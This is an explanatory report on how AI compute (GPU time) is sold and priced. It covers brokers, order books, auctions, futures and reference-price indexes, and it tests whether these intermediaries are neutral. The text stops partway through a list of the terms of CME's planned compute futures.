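# Neutral intermediaries in markets for AI compute: roles, governance and conflicts of interest

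## How is AI compute sold today, and what could an intermediary add?

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. It comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Many of the companies that need compute rent time on machines they don't own. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), a market survey by the law firm Cahill, defines as exclusive use of one specified GPU for one hour.

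Large customers mostly negotiate these rentals in private. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) described the market as "almost entirely bespoke", with a client explaining what it needs and a vendor naming a price. Brokers, marketplaces, price publishers and exchanges now offer to act as intermediaries. Whether they can do so without favouring either side depends on what they do and on what the market lacks without them.

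### What suppliers sell, and to whom

GPU time comes in three main forms. An on-demand customer rents by the hour at a posted rate (the supplier's advertised price, whether or not anyone has paid it) and can stop at any time. A customer who reserves capacity commits to a block of GPUs for months or years, usually at a negotiated discount. A forward contract fixes terms now for capacity that starts later, and can specify the exact chip, number of GPUs, region, network and service level.

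An unused GPU hour cannot be sold later, whatever the type of contract. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats a capacity contract as a claim on a good that nobody can store, that becomes outdated as new chips arrive, and that the seller may fail to deliver.

Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), sell GPU time and also use a lot of it themselves. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a profit-maximising hyperscaler would run a job in-house only if the job is worth more than the rent the same GPUs would fetch outside. The paper uses $2.40 per GPU-hour as the going short-term rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The supply available to outside customers can therefore shrink just because a hyperscaler has found a more valuable internal use for its chips.

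Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI work. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* explains that many of them borrow against expected rent to build their data centers, so a fall in rental prices threatens their lenders too.

The remaining sellers are customers with capacity to spare. *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* (Belt and Thomas, 2026), an article from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), cites a finding that some companies use as little as 5% of the GPU clusters they rent or own. It argues that this can still be sensible, because running short could cost a buyer more than overpaying. But customers with unused reservations can do little today except sell them back to the original supplier. SF Compute, a marketplace for GPU clusters, has built resale into its service to give them another option.

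AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic sign the largest contracts to buy compute. Below them is a large middle group of startups and ordinary companies, each spending far less. *Breadth or Depth*, a newsletter essay by 0xmoonletter on who takes part in compute markets, argues that private deals suit the biggest buyers because they get exactly the capacity they specify, and confidential terms can hide a competitive advantage. The middle group has more use for a benchmark and an easy way to compare offers. If that is right, the middle group would gain the most from an intermediary, even though the largest buyers' deals set the price.

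### Why one GPU-hour is not like another

Brett Harrison, who runs the derivatives company Architect Financial Technologies, told Markets Media (2026) that an "H100 hour" may refer to either of two versions of the chip (SXM or PCIe), on a spot or reserved basis, from a hyperscaler or a neocloud, in the United States or Asia. An hour on a B200, Nvidia's newer model, yields a different amount of work from an hour on an H100, and the ratio depends on the task, memory, network and software. CME Group, the Chicago exchange operator, has therefore planned separate contracts for the two chips.

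Location matters because many jobs have to run close to their data. Belt and Thomas point out that a GPU in Virginia cannot simply replace one in Frankfurt. They also list costs that an hourly price often leaves out, including storage, networking, support, downtime and engineers' setup time.

Even two offers with identical specifications can differ in what they deliver. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, trace the gap to three causes:

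- The links between chips slow down work that many GPUs share. On a server with eight H100s, a standard operation for pooling results scaled at 87% to 93%, depending on the amount of data.
- Heat, faults and other users' jobs reduce what a machine can do at a given moment.
- Some suppliers overstate their capacity or misreport where it is.

Li and colleagues also rated several chips, both from data sheets and with their own calibration. The two ratings for AMD's MI300X differed by about 74%. The size of that gap deserves some caution, because the team is promoting its own unit of measurement and concedes that nobody can reproduce the calibrated ratings from vendors' data sheets. Whatever the gap's exact size, a buyer who compares only hourly prices may be comparing different goods.

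### How large the market is, and how much of it is visible

Published estimates of the market's size range from a few hundred billion dollars a year to more than a trillion, largely because they measure different things. The broadest is in a July 2026 paper by the economist Federico Bandi, who values the services of all the AI computing equipment in place at the end of 2025 at $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, quotes the paper in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Because Bandi values the whole installed stock, his range should include chips that their owners never rent out.

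S&P Global (2026) worked from the supply side, with interviews at 163 vendors, and estimated AI infrastructure revenue at $337 billion in 2025, rising to $1.2 trillion in 2030. Belt and Thomas give a similar figure for 2025, $360 billion, but project about $2.3 trillion for 2030. Their total covers chips, chip rentals, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for model use. It probably counts some money more than once, since token prices have to cover the cost of rentals, which in turn has to cover the cost of chips. Their calculations imply that rentals, the part of the market that matters most to intermediaries in GPU time, will be worth roughly $730 billion to $850 billion in 2030, about a third of the total.

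Most AI compute appears to be sold at undisclosed prices, but no reliable figure exists for the share. Nobody has to report physical compute deals, as the compliance executive Ty Greenberg notes in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026), so there is no public dataset. The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that prices form primarily in "opaque bilateral transactions". Belt and Thomas write that list prices rarely match what large customers pay, and that customers have committed to roughly 92% of new data-center capacity before it is built. The 92% figure measures early commitment, so it can't be used to estimate the share sold at undisclosed prices.

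The prices that are made public are volatile and differ between sources. Belt and Thomas report that an H100 rented for around $8 an hour at the peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in May 2026 that the H100 price had risen 63% in a month, based on data from the index company Ornn. But according to Belt and Thomas, a rival index from Silicon Data had stayed between 11% below and about 25% above its January 2025 level, so it could not have risen by more than about 40% within that range. The two records may not cover the same weeks. Still, a company's budget would have depended on which index it used.

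Belt and Thomas estimate that better information and easier trading could be worth up to $140 billion a year by 2030, partly from better pricing and trading and partly from cheaper loans for data centers. The pricing and trading part assumes that traders can capture 3% to 4% of any industry's size, a rule of thumb BCG carried over from other markets. That part is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, and it doesn't show how much intermediaries would keep.

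### How a futures contract shares out the risk

A company can protect itself from price swings by signing a long reservation, but then it must take the capacity even if it turns out not to need it. A cash-settled future offers price protection without that commitment. It is a standard contract that pays the difference between an agreed price and a later reference price (the published price of a standard unit of compute), and neither side delivers any GPUs.

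Suppose an AI company expects to rent 100 H100s for one month next spring, and a neocloud expects to have 100 H100s to rent out. CME's planned contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about one GPU running for a month, so each side needs 100 contracts, or 73,000 GPU-hours. The AI company buys the contracts and the neocloud sells them at $2.40 per GPU-hour.

| Reference price at the end | Rent for the month | Futures payment | Net result for both |
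|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $219,000 | Neocloud pays AI company $43,800 | $175,200 |
| $1.80 | $131,400 | AI company pays neocloud $43,800 | $175,200 |

Either way, the AI company ends up paying the neocloud $175,200, the price of 73,000 hours at $2.40 each. This is hedging, in which each side gives up the possible gain from a favorable price move in return for protection against an unfavorable one.

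The result is exact only because the example assumes that both companies trade at the reference price. If the AI company's supplier charged $3.20 while the reference price was $3.00, the hedge would leave $14,600 uncovered. Traders call this basis risk, and it is serious in the compute market because GPU-hours differ. Harrison argues that a hedge need not be perfect, as long as it removes enough risk to justify its cost. A hedge also doesn't secure chips, so a company that cannot find capacity at any price gets only money.

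### Five things an intermediary can do

The two companies in the example need services from other firms before they can trade. These services fall into five functions, and most of the firms offering them in late 2026 are new to the work.

**Matching** means finding a counterparty and helping the two sides agree on terms. Compute Exchange and SF Compute run marketplaces for buying and selling actual GPU capacity. The brokerage BGC Group opened a compute division in June 2026.

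**Price reporting** means collecting price data and using it to calculate and publish a reference price. A firm that does this is called an index provider. Silicon Data, Ornn and Compute Desk publish indexes of GPU rental prices.

**Settlement and clearing** make sure that each side gets what the contract promises. A clearing house becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, so it bears the loss if one of them defaults. Nodal Clear would do this for futures that Nodal Exchange and Compute Desk announced in September 2026. In physical deals that Compute Exchange arranges, the buyer and seller carry out the terms directly with each other.

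**Listing derivatives** is the role of a derivatives exchange, a venue for contracts whose value depends on a price. Kalshi, best known as a prediction market, already lists weekly and monthly compute contracts. CME, Intercontinental Exchange, Nodal and Architect have announced compute futures. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that exchanges including Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval in mid-November.

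**Coordinating access** goes beyond trade. An intermediary pools capacity from many owners, or decides who gets scarce capacity on grounds other than the highest bid. The clearest example is China's national compute network, a state project included in the country's strategic infrastructure for the 15th Five-Year Plan. The US government has leaned towards the market, with a 2025 plan to widen access for startups and academics by improving the financial market for compute.

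A single firm can perform several of these functions, alone or through affiliates (companies under the same ownership or control). This can be convenient for customers, but it also tends to raise doubts about the firm's neutrality.

### Four tests of neutrality

A neutral intermediary serves both sides of a market and has no stake in which side gets the better deal, which supplier gets the business or what price they agree on. Some intermediaries describe themselves as neutral, as Compute Exchange does when it advertises its marketplace for used GPUs as "market-neutral", but the label alone proves little. Four tests make the claim more specific.

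*Ownership.* Does anyone who buys, sells or trades compute own or control any part of the intermediary? Managers can know what an owner with a stake in the outcome wants even if the owner gives no orders.

An intermediary fails the *trading positions* test if it, an owner or an affiliate holds GPU capacity or contracts whose value moves with the price. Suppose an index provider's affiliate has bought 10,000 of the contracts in the example. They cover 7.3 million GPU-hours, so the affiliate gains $73,000 for each cent the published price rises. A market maker, a trading firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell so that others can trade immediately, takes on positions as part of its job, so it can fail this test even if it is useful and honest.

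An intermediary that charges a percentage of the price earns more when prices rise, which gives it an interest in common with sellers. A flat fee per GPU-hour removes that bias but still rewards volume. 0xmoonletter writes that exchanges depend on transaction fees and indexes on data licensing, and that they have needs more than incentives of their own. That seems too generous, because a firm that needs volume has a reason to list a contract before the price behind it is reliable.

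*Access to confidential information.* What does the intermediary learn about its users, and who else can see it? A broker may know that an AI lab must find 5,000 GPUs by March, and a supplier that learned this could raise its quote. Some functions require such information. A clearing house, for example, has to know its members' positions to judge whether they can pay. For these functions, the test is whether the information can reach anyone who sells capacity or trades on the price.

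## How do brokers, marketplaces and auctions match buyers with GPU capacity?

A company that needs GPUs can negotiate with suppliers one at a time or go through a broker, a request-for-quotation marketplace, an order book or an auction. A broker decides case by case whom to call and which quotes to pass on. The operator of an order book or an auction writes rules in advance and applies them to everyone, so it can favour one side only through the rules or its own trading.

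### Buying through a broker

Suppose a startup wants 512 H100s in Europe for six months. It gives a broker those requirements, and the broker asks suppliers for quotes. The startup picks one or two suppliers, negotiates the price starting from their quotes, and signs a contract directly with the one it chooses. Only the broker sees every quote. The buyer, the supplier or both can pay the broker's commission. If the supplier pays it, the buyer may never learn how much it adds to the price.

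A pure broker never owns the capacity, while a reseller buys GPU time and sells it on at a markup, which gives it a direct stake in the price. The same firm can act as a broker in one deal and a reseller in the next.

Most critics of brokers sell an alternative. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, which draws heavily on interviews with a would-be competitor, describes startups that rented GPUs with the wrong storage or networking, or lost a signed contract when a higher bidder appeared. SF Compute argues that customers would rather deal with whoever holds "the keys to the cluster" than with a chain of middlemen. Still, the newer venues have not replaced brokers. BGC has only just entered the brokerage business, and Compute Exchange invites brokers and resellers to join its referral program. How much capacity brokers place is unknown.

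### Requesting quotes on Compute Exchange

Compute Exchange does much of a broker's work through a website. A buyer enters the chip, quantity, location, dates and service level it wants, and the company routes the request to providers it believes have matching capacity. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange adds GPU inventory manager to simplify AI infrastructure purchases* (2026) reports that since September, buyers have also been able to browse listings from more than 100 providers, including capacity that will come online later.

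Each provider sets its own price. The buyer sees that price along with the specifications, benchmark results, location and service commitments, but learns the provider's name only after shortlisting the offer. Providers pay a platform fee when a deal closes. Buyers pay nothing, according to Compute Exchange's slide deck *AI is Still Killing Innovation* (2025), which mentions a "small commission" for providers but doesn't give the rate. Providers can raise their quotes to cover the commission, so buyers may still bear some of it.

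Carmen Li, the chief executive, told SiliconANGLE that the company owns no GPUs and doesn't take positions. Her statement describes the marketplace itself, but one of its founders also runs a large trading firm, and Li founded the index provider Silicon Data.

Compute Exchange launched in January 2025 as an auction-based "neutral exchange" and held its first public auction that February. Network World's *Compute Exchange aims to disrupt AI compute access with auction-based platform* describes the procedure. Buyers entered legally binding bids for a configuration, and all providers had already accepted the same standard service agreement. After an open bidding period, buyers had two hours in which they could raise their bids but not cancel them. In April 2025 the company planned to hold auctions weekly and eventually daily. By September 2026, however, it used requests and listings, and automated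 matching was still a goal. An auction needs several bidders who want comparable capacity at the same time, and Compute Exchange may not have had enough of them.

Its early volume figures count what providers offered, which could be far more than anyone bought. The Compute Exchange announcement of April 2025 cited more than $1 billion in "compute supply", and its then chief executive, Simeon Bochev, said in AI Street's *Compute Exchange's Simeon Bochev on making a market for compute* that it had attracted over 80,000 GPUs in supply in about five months. Li later told SiliconANGLE that the company was profitable, with more than seven figures of revenue so far in 2026, but that it had been able to fill no more than about 40% of the volume requested because its inventory was limited. Requests ranged from one node (a server, usually with eight GPUs) to 20,000 nodes, so a few very large requests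 could account for much of the shortfall.

### Trading on SF Compute's order book

SF Compute matches buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. A buyer chooses a hardware configuration, a number of nodes, a start and end time, and the most it will pay per node-hour. According to *Orders*, a page of SF Compute's user documentation, the trade goes through at once if a matching offer is already on the book. Otherwise, the system cancels the order unless the buyer has asked to leave it standing. By default, a buyer gets everything it asked for or nothing, while a seller's offer can be split among several buyers.

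The order placed first sets the price, according to SF Compute's *Sell unused compute time*. If a seller is waiting at $15 per node-hour and a buyer arrives who would pay $18, the buyer pays $15, or about $1.88 per GPU-hour. If the buyer's order had been placed first, the price would have been $18 per node-hour.

Users can see the size, dates and limit price of open orders, as well as recent trades, but SF Compute promises in *Orderbook* that the data never reveal who placed the orders. Only sellers pay a fee, which combines a fixed amount per node-hour with a percentage of the sale. SF Compute can change both parts and charge organizations different rates. eWeek's *SF Compute Raises $40M to Build Marketplace for AI Compute Capacity* (2025) put the total at roughly 10% of each transaction, which would leave the seller in the example with about $13.50 of a $15 sale.

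The book also supports "callable" purchases, which would be hard to arrange by phone. The buyer agrees in advance to give up its time to anyone who pays a set price, up to 1.5 times the most the buyer was willing to pay. In SF Compute's example, a customer buys at $20 per node-hour and the system immediately relists the time at $25. If someone pays that, the customer's machines stop with at most a minute's warning and it collects $25 less the fee. This suits jobs that can restart from a saved copy. In return for accepting interruptions, the customer can reserve more than its account limit would otherwise allow.

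SF Compute trades for itself on the marketplace it operates. The company began as an AI lab that had bought too large a cluster and had to sublet it. It says it now builds and runs clusters for investors who own the hardware, and leases them out. One of its products, givemeanode, buys time on the order book, resells what it doesn't need and bids for future dates. In September 2026 SF Compute published an account of this strategy and called it market making. The sample code uses the same interface that customers use, and nothing in it suggests access to privileged information. But because the order book is anonymous, other traders can't tell when they are dealing with SF Compute.

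eWeek reported in November 2025 that the company managed more than $100 million of hardware, comprising several thousand GPUs. Its chief executive declined to disclose revenue or the number of users.

### Auctions, running and planned

Two smaller firms opened auctions in the summer of 2026. On Fluence (2026), buyers can post a request for providers to bid on, or providers can list a cluster for buyers to bid on. The auction started with more than 6,000 GPUs in 13 countries. Fluence also sells its own on-demand GPU cloud.

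The startup Computable offered a cluster of H100 nodes at auction by the week, from August to January. According to its *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026), buyers submitted sealed bids for the number of nodes and the weeks they wanted, winners paid what they had bid, and the company promised to publish every clearing price. Computable also has a standing offer to buy back unused time, so it trades with its own customers.

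The most ambitious design is still a plan. In July 2025 Auctionomics and OneChronos announced what they called the first financial market for GPU compute. Auctionomics is the auction-design firm of Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics, and Silvia Console Battilana. OneChronos runs an electronic venue for trading US shares. Their market would work roughly like this:

1. A participant describes what it wants, including acceptable substitutes. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, expects AI agents to turn ordinary English into structured bids.
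2. Software searches all the bids and offers together for the most valuable combination of trades.
3. Each matched buyer and seller enters a forward contract with the other.

Prices would therefore come from the bids as a group, with no supplier quoting a rate. The announcement gives OneChronos no trading role, but omits the fee, the exact pricing rule and who would see the bids. Milgrom also declined to explain to Upstarts Media the standard unit participants would trade, calling it "part of the magic sauce". Outsiders would need that definition to judge whether the market is neutral, because it determines how much of one supplier's chip counts as equal to another's.

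Salmon wrote in September 2025 that the partners were hinting at an imminent launch. By early December 2026, no launch had been publicly reported, and OneChronos had not named any participants. The company did, however, recently open a venue for trading currencies, according to WatersTechnology's *The race to ‘financialize’ GPU compute set to ratchet up*.

### Why bid on a package?

A large training run needs many connected GPUs at once, often for weeks without a break. Half the cluster, or half the weeks, may be worth much less than half the price. Buyers also consider alternatives. Salmon gives the example of a buyer who prefers B200s but would accept a larger number of H100 hours for slightly less money. A combinatorial auction, which accepts bids on combinations, lets buyers express both kinds of preference.

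For example, an operator might auction two weeks of access to one cluster. A needs both weeks and bids $100,000 for them together, but nothing for either week alone. B bids $60,000 for week one, and C bids $30,000 for week two. Under package bidding, the operator compares A's $100,000 with the combined $90,000 from B and C, and A wins. If winners pay their bids, A pays $100,000. Under another common rule, A pays $90,000, the total of the bids it displaced, so it has no reason to bid less than the cluster is worth to it.

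If the seller auctions each week separately, A has to bid without knowing whether it will win both weeks. The table assumes sealed bids, with winners paying what they bid.

| How the weeks are sold | Who wins | Seller receives | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a package | A wins both | $100,000 | Gets the two weeks it needs |
| Separately; A bids $50,000 for each | B wins week one, A wins week two | $110,000 | Pays $50,000 for a week it can't use |
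| Separately; A guesses well and bids $61,000 and $31,000 | A wins both | $92,000 | Gets both weeks for $8,000 less |
| Separately; A stays out | B and C | $90,000 | Gets nothing and pays nothing |

Economists call the risk A faces in the second row the exposure problem. The seller does best there, but only because A made a costly mistake, and a buyer who sees the risk will bid cautiously or stay away. If C still wanted week two at $30,000, A could resell it and reduce its loss to $20,000 before fees.

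SF Compute's order book solves part of the problem by letting A place one all-or-nothing order for both weeks. But it matches orders as they arrive, without comparing them first. Suppose the seller lists the cluster at $45,000 a week and accepts partial sales. If A arrives first, it gets both weeks for $90,000. If B arrives first, it gets week one for $45,000. A's order can then no longer be filled and C's bid is too low, so week two stays unsold. An auction avoids this by collecting all the bids before choosing, but everyone has to wait.

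Package bidding has drawbacks too. The number of possible packages grows so fast that a sale of 26 separate weeks allows about 67 million combinations, of which only 351 are unbroken blocks. The operator therefore needs a compact way to write bids and powerful software to choose among them. Package bidding can also favour big buyers. In the example, B and C could beat A by adding just over $10,000 between them, but each would rather the other paid it. They could therefore lose even if B would pay up to $70,000 and C up to $35,000, which together is more than the cluster is worth to A.

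### Rules that can tilt a market

Every operator must decide who may take part. Checks on identity and funds protect sellers from buyers who can't pay, but they favor companies with cash on hand. Restrictions on resale matter more where the operator is also a supplier. On its marketplace for unused reservations, AWS requires sellers to have a US bank account, to have held the reservation for at least 30 days and to have at least a month left on it. These rules may deter abuse, but they also limit how much resold capacity competes with Amazon's own. SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) allow customers to resell only with the company's prior authorization.

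The intermediary then chooses which offers a buyer sees, and in what order. A marketplace that ranks by hourly price alone rewards suppliers who charge separately for storage and networking. Compute Exchange hides providers' names at first, which should help small neoclouds compete with famous ones. But the company also chooses which providers receive each request, and a buyer who sees no names can't easily notice that a good supplier is missing.

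Timing rules shift money between market participants. When two bids are equal, Computable favours the earlier one, which rewards buyers who commit before they know much about demand. SF Compute instead favours whoever arrives second, giving them any gap between the buyer's and seller's limit prices. Traders with software that watches the book all day, including SF Compute's own product, can therefore profit from people who leave an order standing.

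How much to disclose is the hardest choice, because the same information can help a small buyer and hurt a large one. An open order book lets newcomers see what others are paying, but it also lets suppliers see every large order, and with so few customers of that size, they may guess who placed it. Sealed bids protect large buyers but keep small ones from seeing what others are offering. Compute Exchange's first auctions favoured sellers in the last two hours, when buyers could only raise their bids.

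Even an open order book may not produce price data that others can freely use. SF Compute's terms give the company ownership of all bids, prices and volumes from its marketplace, and bar customers from redistributing them without its written consent. An outside researcher would need the company's permission to check the market's prices and publish the results.

### How much do buyers save?

Operators claim large savings but give little evidence for them. In its 2025 slide deck, Compute Exchange promises buyers savings of "30% or more" on one slide and "up to 30%" on another, and doesn't specify the baseline price. If the baseline is the list price, a 30% discount may be no better than what a good negotiator already gets, because large customers rarely pay list prices. *The market behind AI hardware*, from the GPU hardware marketplace Stoa, shows a saving of $156,000 on eight servers but labels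 the prices as illustrative.

SF Compute reports that customers recover an average of 25% of what they spend by reselling time, which turns a purchase price of $4.50 per GPU-hour into a "realized" price of $3.375. That figure spreads the net cost over every hour purchased, including the hours the customer sold. Suppose a customer spends $100,000 on about 22,200 GPU-hours, resells a third of them and gets $25,000 back. It has paid $75,000 for the 14,800 hours it kept, or about $5.06 each. That is more than $4.50, but much less than the $6.75 it would have paid per useful hour if the spare third had sat idle. Resale therefore reduces the cost of buying too much, but it doesn't show that SF Compute's prices are lower than anyone else's.

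The evidence on speed also comes from an interested party. Gcore, a cloud provider that sold through Compute Exchange's first auction, said in Compute Exchange's announcement that it had closed deals in minutes instead of weeks. Gcore has first-hand knowledge of those deals, but Compute Exchange calls it a long-term partner in the same announcement.

No independent study appears to have compared these venues with direct negotiation. A fair test would collect quotes through each channel on the same day for the same chips, region, dates and service level, and would count failed requests as well as completed deals. Counting the failures could change the result considerably. If Compute Exchange fills at most 40% of the volume that buyers request, an average saving on completed deals leaves out the buyers who found nothing, who may have wanted the scarcest chips.

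## How is a reference price for GPU time made, and how could it be distorted?

Most GPU deals are private, so an index provider has to estimate the market price from the part of the market it can see. That may be suppliers' posted rates, trades on a few marketplaces, or survey answers from buyers and sellers. The provider then decides which prices to count and how much weight to give each one.

### How an index provider gets to one number

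The most detailed public method is in *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), by the London index firm CF Benchmarks. The firm marked the document as a draft that its oversight body had not approved, so the final rules may differ, but it shows the choices that any provider of a reference price has to make.

An index provider first needs a standard unit. CF Benchmarks chose one hour on one H100 in the SXM version, rented on demand. That excludes the PCIe version, reserved capacity and spot rentals, which are usually cheaper because the supplier can take the machine back. A narrow unit keeps unlike prices out of the average, but a company with a one-year reservation pays a price the index doesn't measure.

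CF Benchmarks uses only posted rates as inputs, which its software collects from 15 providers, none of them hyperscalers. Two providers, RunPod and Vast.ai, seem to supply prices directly, while prices from the other 13 come through Shadeform, a platform that lists capacity from many clouds. If the Shadeform connection failed for more than 24 hours, only two providers would remain, and the method requires at least five.

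Posted rates are easy to collect, and anyone can check them. Recorded trades show what buyers paid, but outsiders can see few of them, and the visible ones may all come from one marketplace. Surveys can cover private contracts, but their accuracy depends on people remembering correctly and answering honestly.

GPU-hours also differ in quality, so the provider must either exclude the unusual ones or convert them into the standard unit. CF Benchmarks mostly excludes them, while Silicon Data converts them. In *Silicon Data’s Carmen Li details practicalities of GPU futures market* (Bulusu, 2026), Li, the company's chief executive, described a mathematical procedure for identifying what drives price differences between GPUs. Suppose such a model estimates that SXM chips rent for 20% more than PCIe chips. A PCIe offer at $2.00 then counts as $2.40. If the true premium is only 10%, it should have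 counted as $2.20. In an index where PCIe offers carry a third of the weight, that error adds almost seven cents to the published price. Conversion lets a provider use many more prices, but outsiders cannot check the result without the model.

Most providers then remove prices that look wrong. CF Benchmarks drops a supplier if its average price has changed by more than 33% since the last accepted value, or is more than 60% away from the median (the middle value) of the remaining suppliers. The supplier returns once its price is within 30% of the median. GPU Markets, a small project that publishes its code, uses a rule that adapts to how spread out the prices are. Its paper *Three integration patterns for a GPU compute derivatives market* (2026) sets the cutoff at three times the prices' median distance from their median. With prices of $2.10, $2.20, $2.30, $2.40 and $3.60, that median distance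 is $0.10, so the rule keeps prices from $2.00 to $2.60 and removes the $3.60 price.

Filters like these can also remove real price changes. Suppose several of CF Benchmarks' suppliers run short of chips and raise their price from $2.40 to $3.30 within an hour. That is a 37.5% increase, so the index excludes them. As long as at least five others still charge $2.40, the index stays at $2.40 and does not reflect the shortage. The index includes the suppliers that reacted first again only when the median of the others' prices reaches about $2.54, or they cut their own prices.

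After filtering, CF Benchmarks gives every quote equal weight, so a supplier with more listings counts for more, up to a cap of 25% of the total weight. It applies the cap only once, so a supplier can still end up above 25%. Suppose one supplier has 50 of 100 quotes, a second has 24, and several small ones share the other 26. The cap cuts the first supplier's share from 50% to 25% and spreads the excess over the rest in proportion to their quotes, which raises the second supplier's share from 24% to 36%.

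Finally, an index provider must decide how to publish values and correct mistakes. CF Benchmarks plans to publish every hour without smoothing, so that traders can reproduce each value from the prices at that moment. If fewer than five suppliers pass the filters, it repeats the previous value and notifies its licensees. Silicon Data restated past values of its index in December 2025, according to the training company AI CERTs. A restatement can improve a series used for research, but a futures contract that has already paid out can't easily be repriced. An index that settles contracts therefore needs a deadline after which the published value stands, even if it is wrong. CF Benchmarks' draft has no such deadline.

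### What the index providers disclose

CME chose Silicon Data's indexes for its futures. When Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index, it cited 3.5 million price points from various rental platforms. One supplier can account for thousands of price points, so that figure doesn't show how many independent suppliers are behind the price. The futures will track on-demand prices at neoclouds only, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. Silicon Data doesn't appear to publish the list of neoclouds or their weights.

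Ornn describes its index as the first for compute to use only "printed transactions", meaning recorded trades, and Intercontinental Exchange plans to base futures on it (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Ornn also runs a venue that matches buyers and sellers of compute, according to the technology broadcaster theCUBE, so some of those trades may come from its own customers. Ornn doesn't seem to disclose how many trades enter the index on a normal day or where they took place. Without this information, outsiders can't judge how far a single trade could move the index.

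The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, describes an hourly average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with more weight on hyperscalers. Each supplier contributes at most one price an hour. For the H100, the firm also blends in contract surveys gradually, so that a new survey doesn't make the index jump. The firm does not publish the weights, the list of suppliers, or the size of the price jump that its filter rejects.

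SemiAnalysis publishes a separate index of one-year H100 contracts, based on surveys of neoclouds and buyers. According to its article *The Great GPU Shortage*, the firm also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent. That work should give it a better view of private deals than most index providers have, but also some interest in how those deals turn out.

An index can rely on very few suppliers. Pulse, an H100 index, takes the median of prices at five neoclouds and will publish with as few as three. By contrast, the crypto exchange Helix bases an H100 contract on a price feed from the firm Squaretower. Helix's *NVIDIA H100 Hourly Perp (H100)* describes the feed as a weighted average of quotes from dozens of suppliers, including large clouds, after adjustments for contract length, configuration and region.

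| Index | Main inputs | Suppliers or venues | How prices combine | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | Rental listings | Unknown | Adjustment by a model | Supplier list, weights, model |
| Ornn | Recorded trades | Unknown | Unclear | Number of trades and where they occurred |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Collected prices, plus surveys for the H100 | Unknown | Weighted mean | Supplier list, weights, filter settings |
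| CF Benchmarks draft | Posted rates | 15, all named | Mean of quotes with a 25% cap | Policy on expert judgment (available on request) |
| GPU Markets | Posted rates | 12 venues | Median after removing outliers | Little or nothing |
| Pulse | Posted rates | 5 neoclouds | Median | Unclear |

None of these providers appears to have published an independent audit of its index. In August 2026, the CFTC asked the public whether anyone had audited the trade data behind compute prices. It also asked whether it should allow futures that settle on data it can't observe or verify.

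GPU Markets offers a partial substitute for an audit. Anyone can run its code on its stored data, and it logs every price it removes. GPU Markets, which is promoting a rival index to Ornn's, argues that a settlement price should be reproducible in this way, and criticizes Ornn for both owning an index and planning an exchange to trade on it. But recomputing GPU Markets' index would reveal nothing about private deals, because its *Methodology* limits the index to advertised rates.

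### How far apart the published prices are

The best-documented gap between indexes is for the H100 in the spring of 2026. Ornn's index climbed to about $3.20 and then fell back to $2.63 by late May, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to Silicon Data's indexes, reports these figures from a chart by Silicon Data's head of research, Steve Hou. At Ornn's peak, the gap was probably at least 56 cents, worth more than $400,000 on 1,000 contracts of CME's size.

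The guide suggests that Ornn's index swung more because it covers a narrower part of the market. That could be right, but the explanation favors Silicon Data, and the guide gives no evidence about Ornn's inputs. A steadier index isn't necessarily more accurate, and Ornn's may have swung more because trade prices react faster than advertised prices.

Published prices for the B200 were further apart. SemiAnalysis put it at $3.68 in April 2026. Late that month Ornn's index stood at $4.95, up from $2.31 in early March, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. The unofficial guide gives Silicon Data's price as about $5.30, probably in June, and reports a 24% rise in March. But GPU Markets found that advertised B200 prices had fallen 28% over the six months to mid-April. Timing could explain some of these differences, since a price can fall all winter and rise in March, but it probably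 doesn't explain all of the 35% gap between SemiAnalysis and Ornn in April.

Including hyperscalers can make an even bigger difference. The guide puts the H100 at about $2.60 from neoclouds and $7.40 from hyperscalers. If hyperscalers had a quarter of the weight in an index, the average would be $3.80. SemiAnalysis' composite was $2.80 in March 2026, even though it gives hyperscalers extra weight, so it must use hyperscaler prices much lower than $7.40. This may be because it relies more on prices that move with the market than on fixed list prices, but a reader can't confirm that from the published method.

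SemiAnalysis' figures also show how an index can miss a shortage. Its H100 composite barely moved between October 2025 and March 2026, from $2.84 to $2.80. Over the same months, its typical range for longer H100 contracts rose from $1.45–1.95 to $2.00–2.70, an increase of about 38% at the midpoint. By February, SemiAnalysis was listing on-demand H100s as sold out. An index of posted rates may be least reliable during a shortage, when buyers most need protection, because they can't rent GPUs at the posted price if none are available.

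### The terms of CME's planned contracts

CME's planned futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes each cover 730 GPU-hours and settle in cash. The other main terms are in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026):

- The price moves in steps of one cent per GPU-hour, worth $7.30 per contract.
- CME will list a contract for each of the next 36 months, and trading in each one stops on the last business day of its month.
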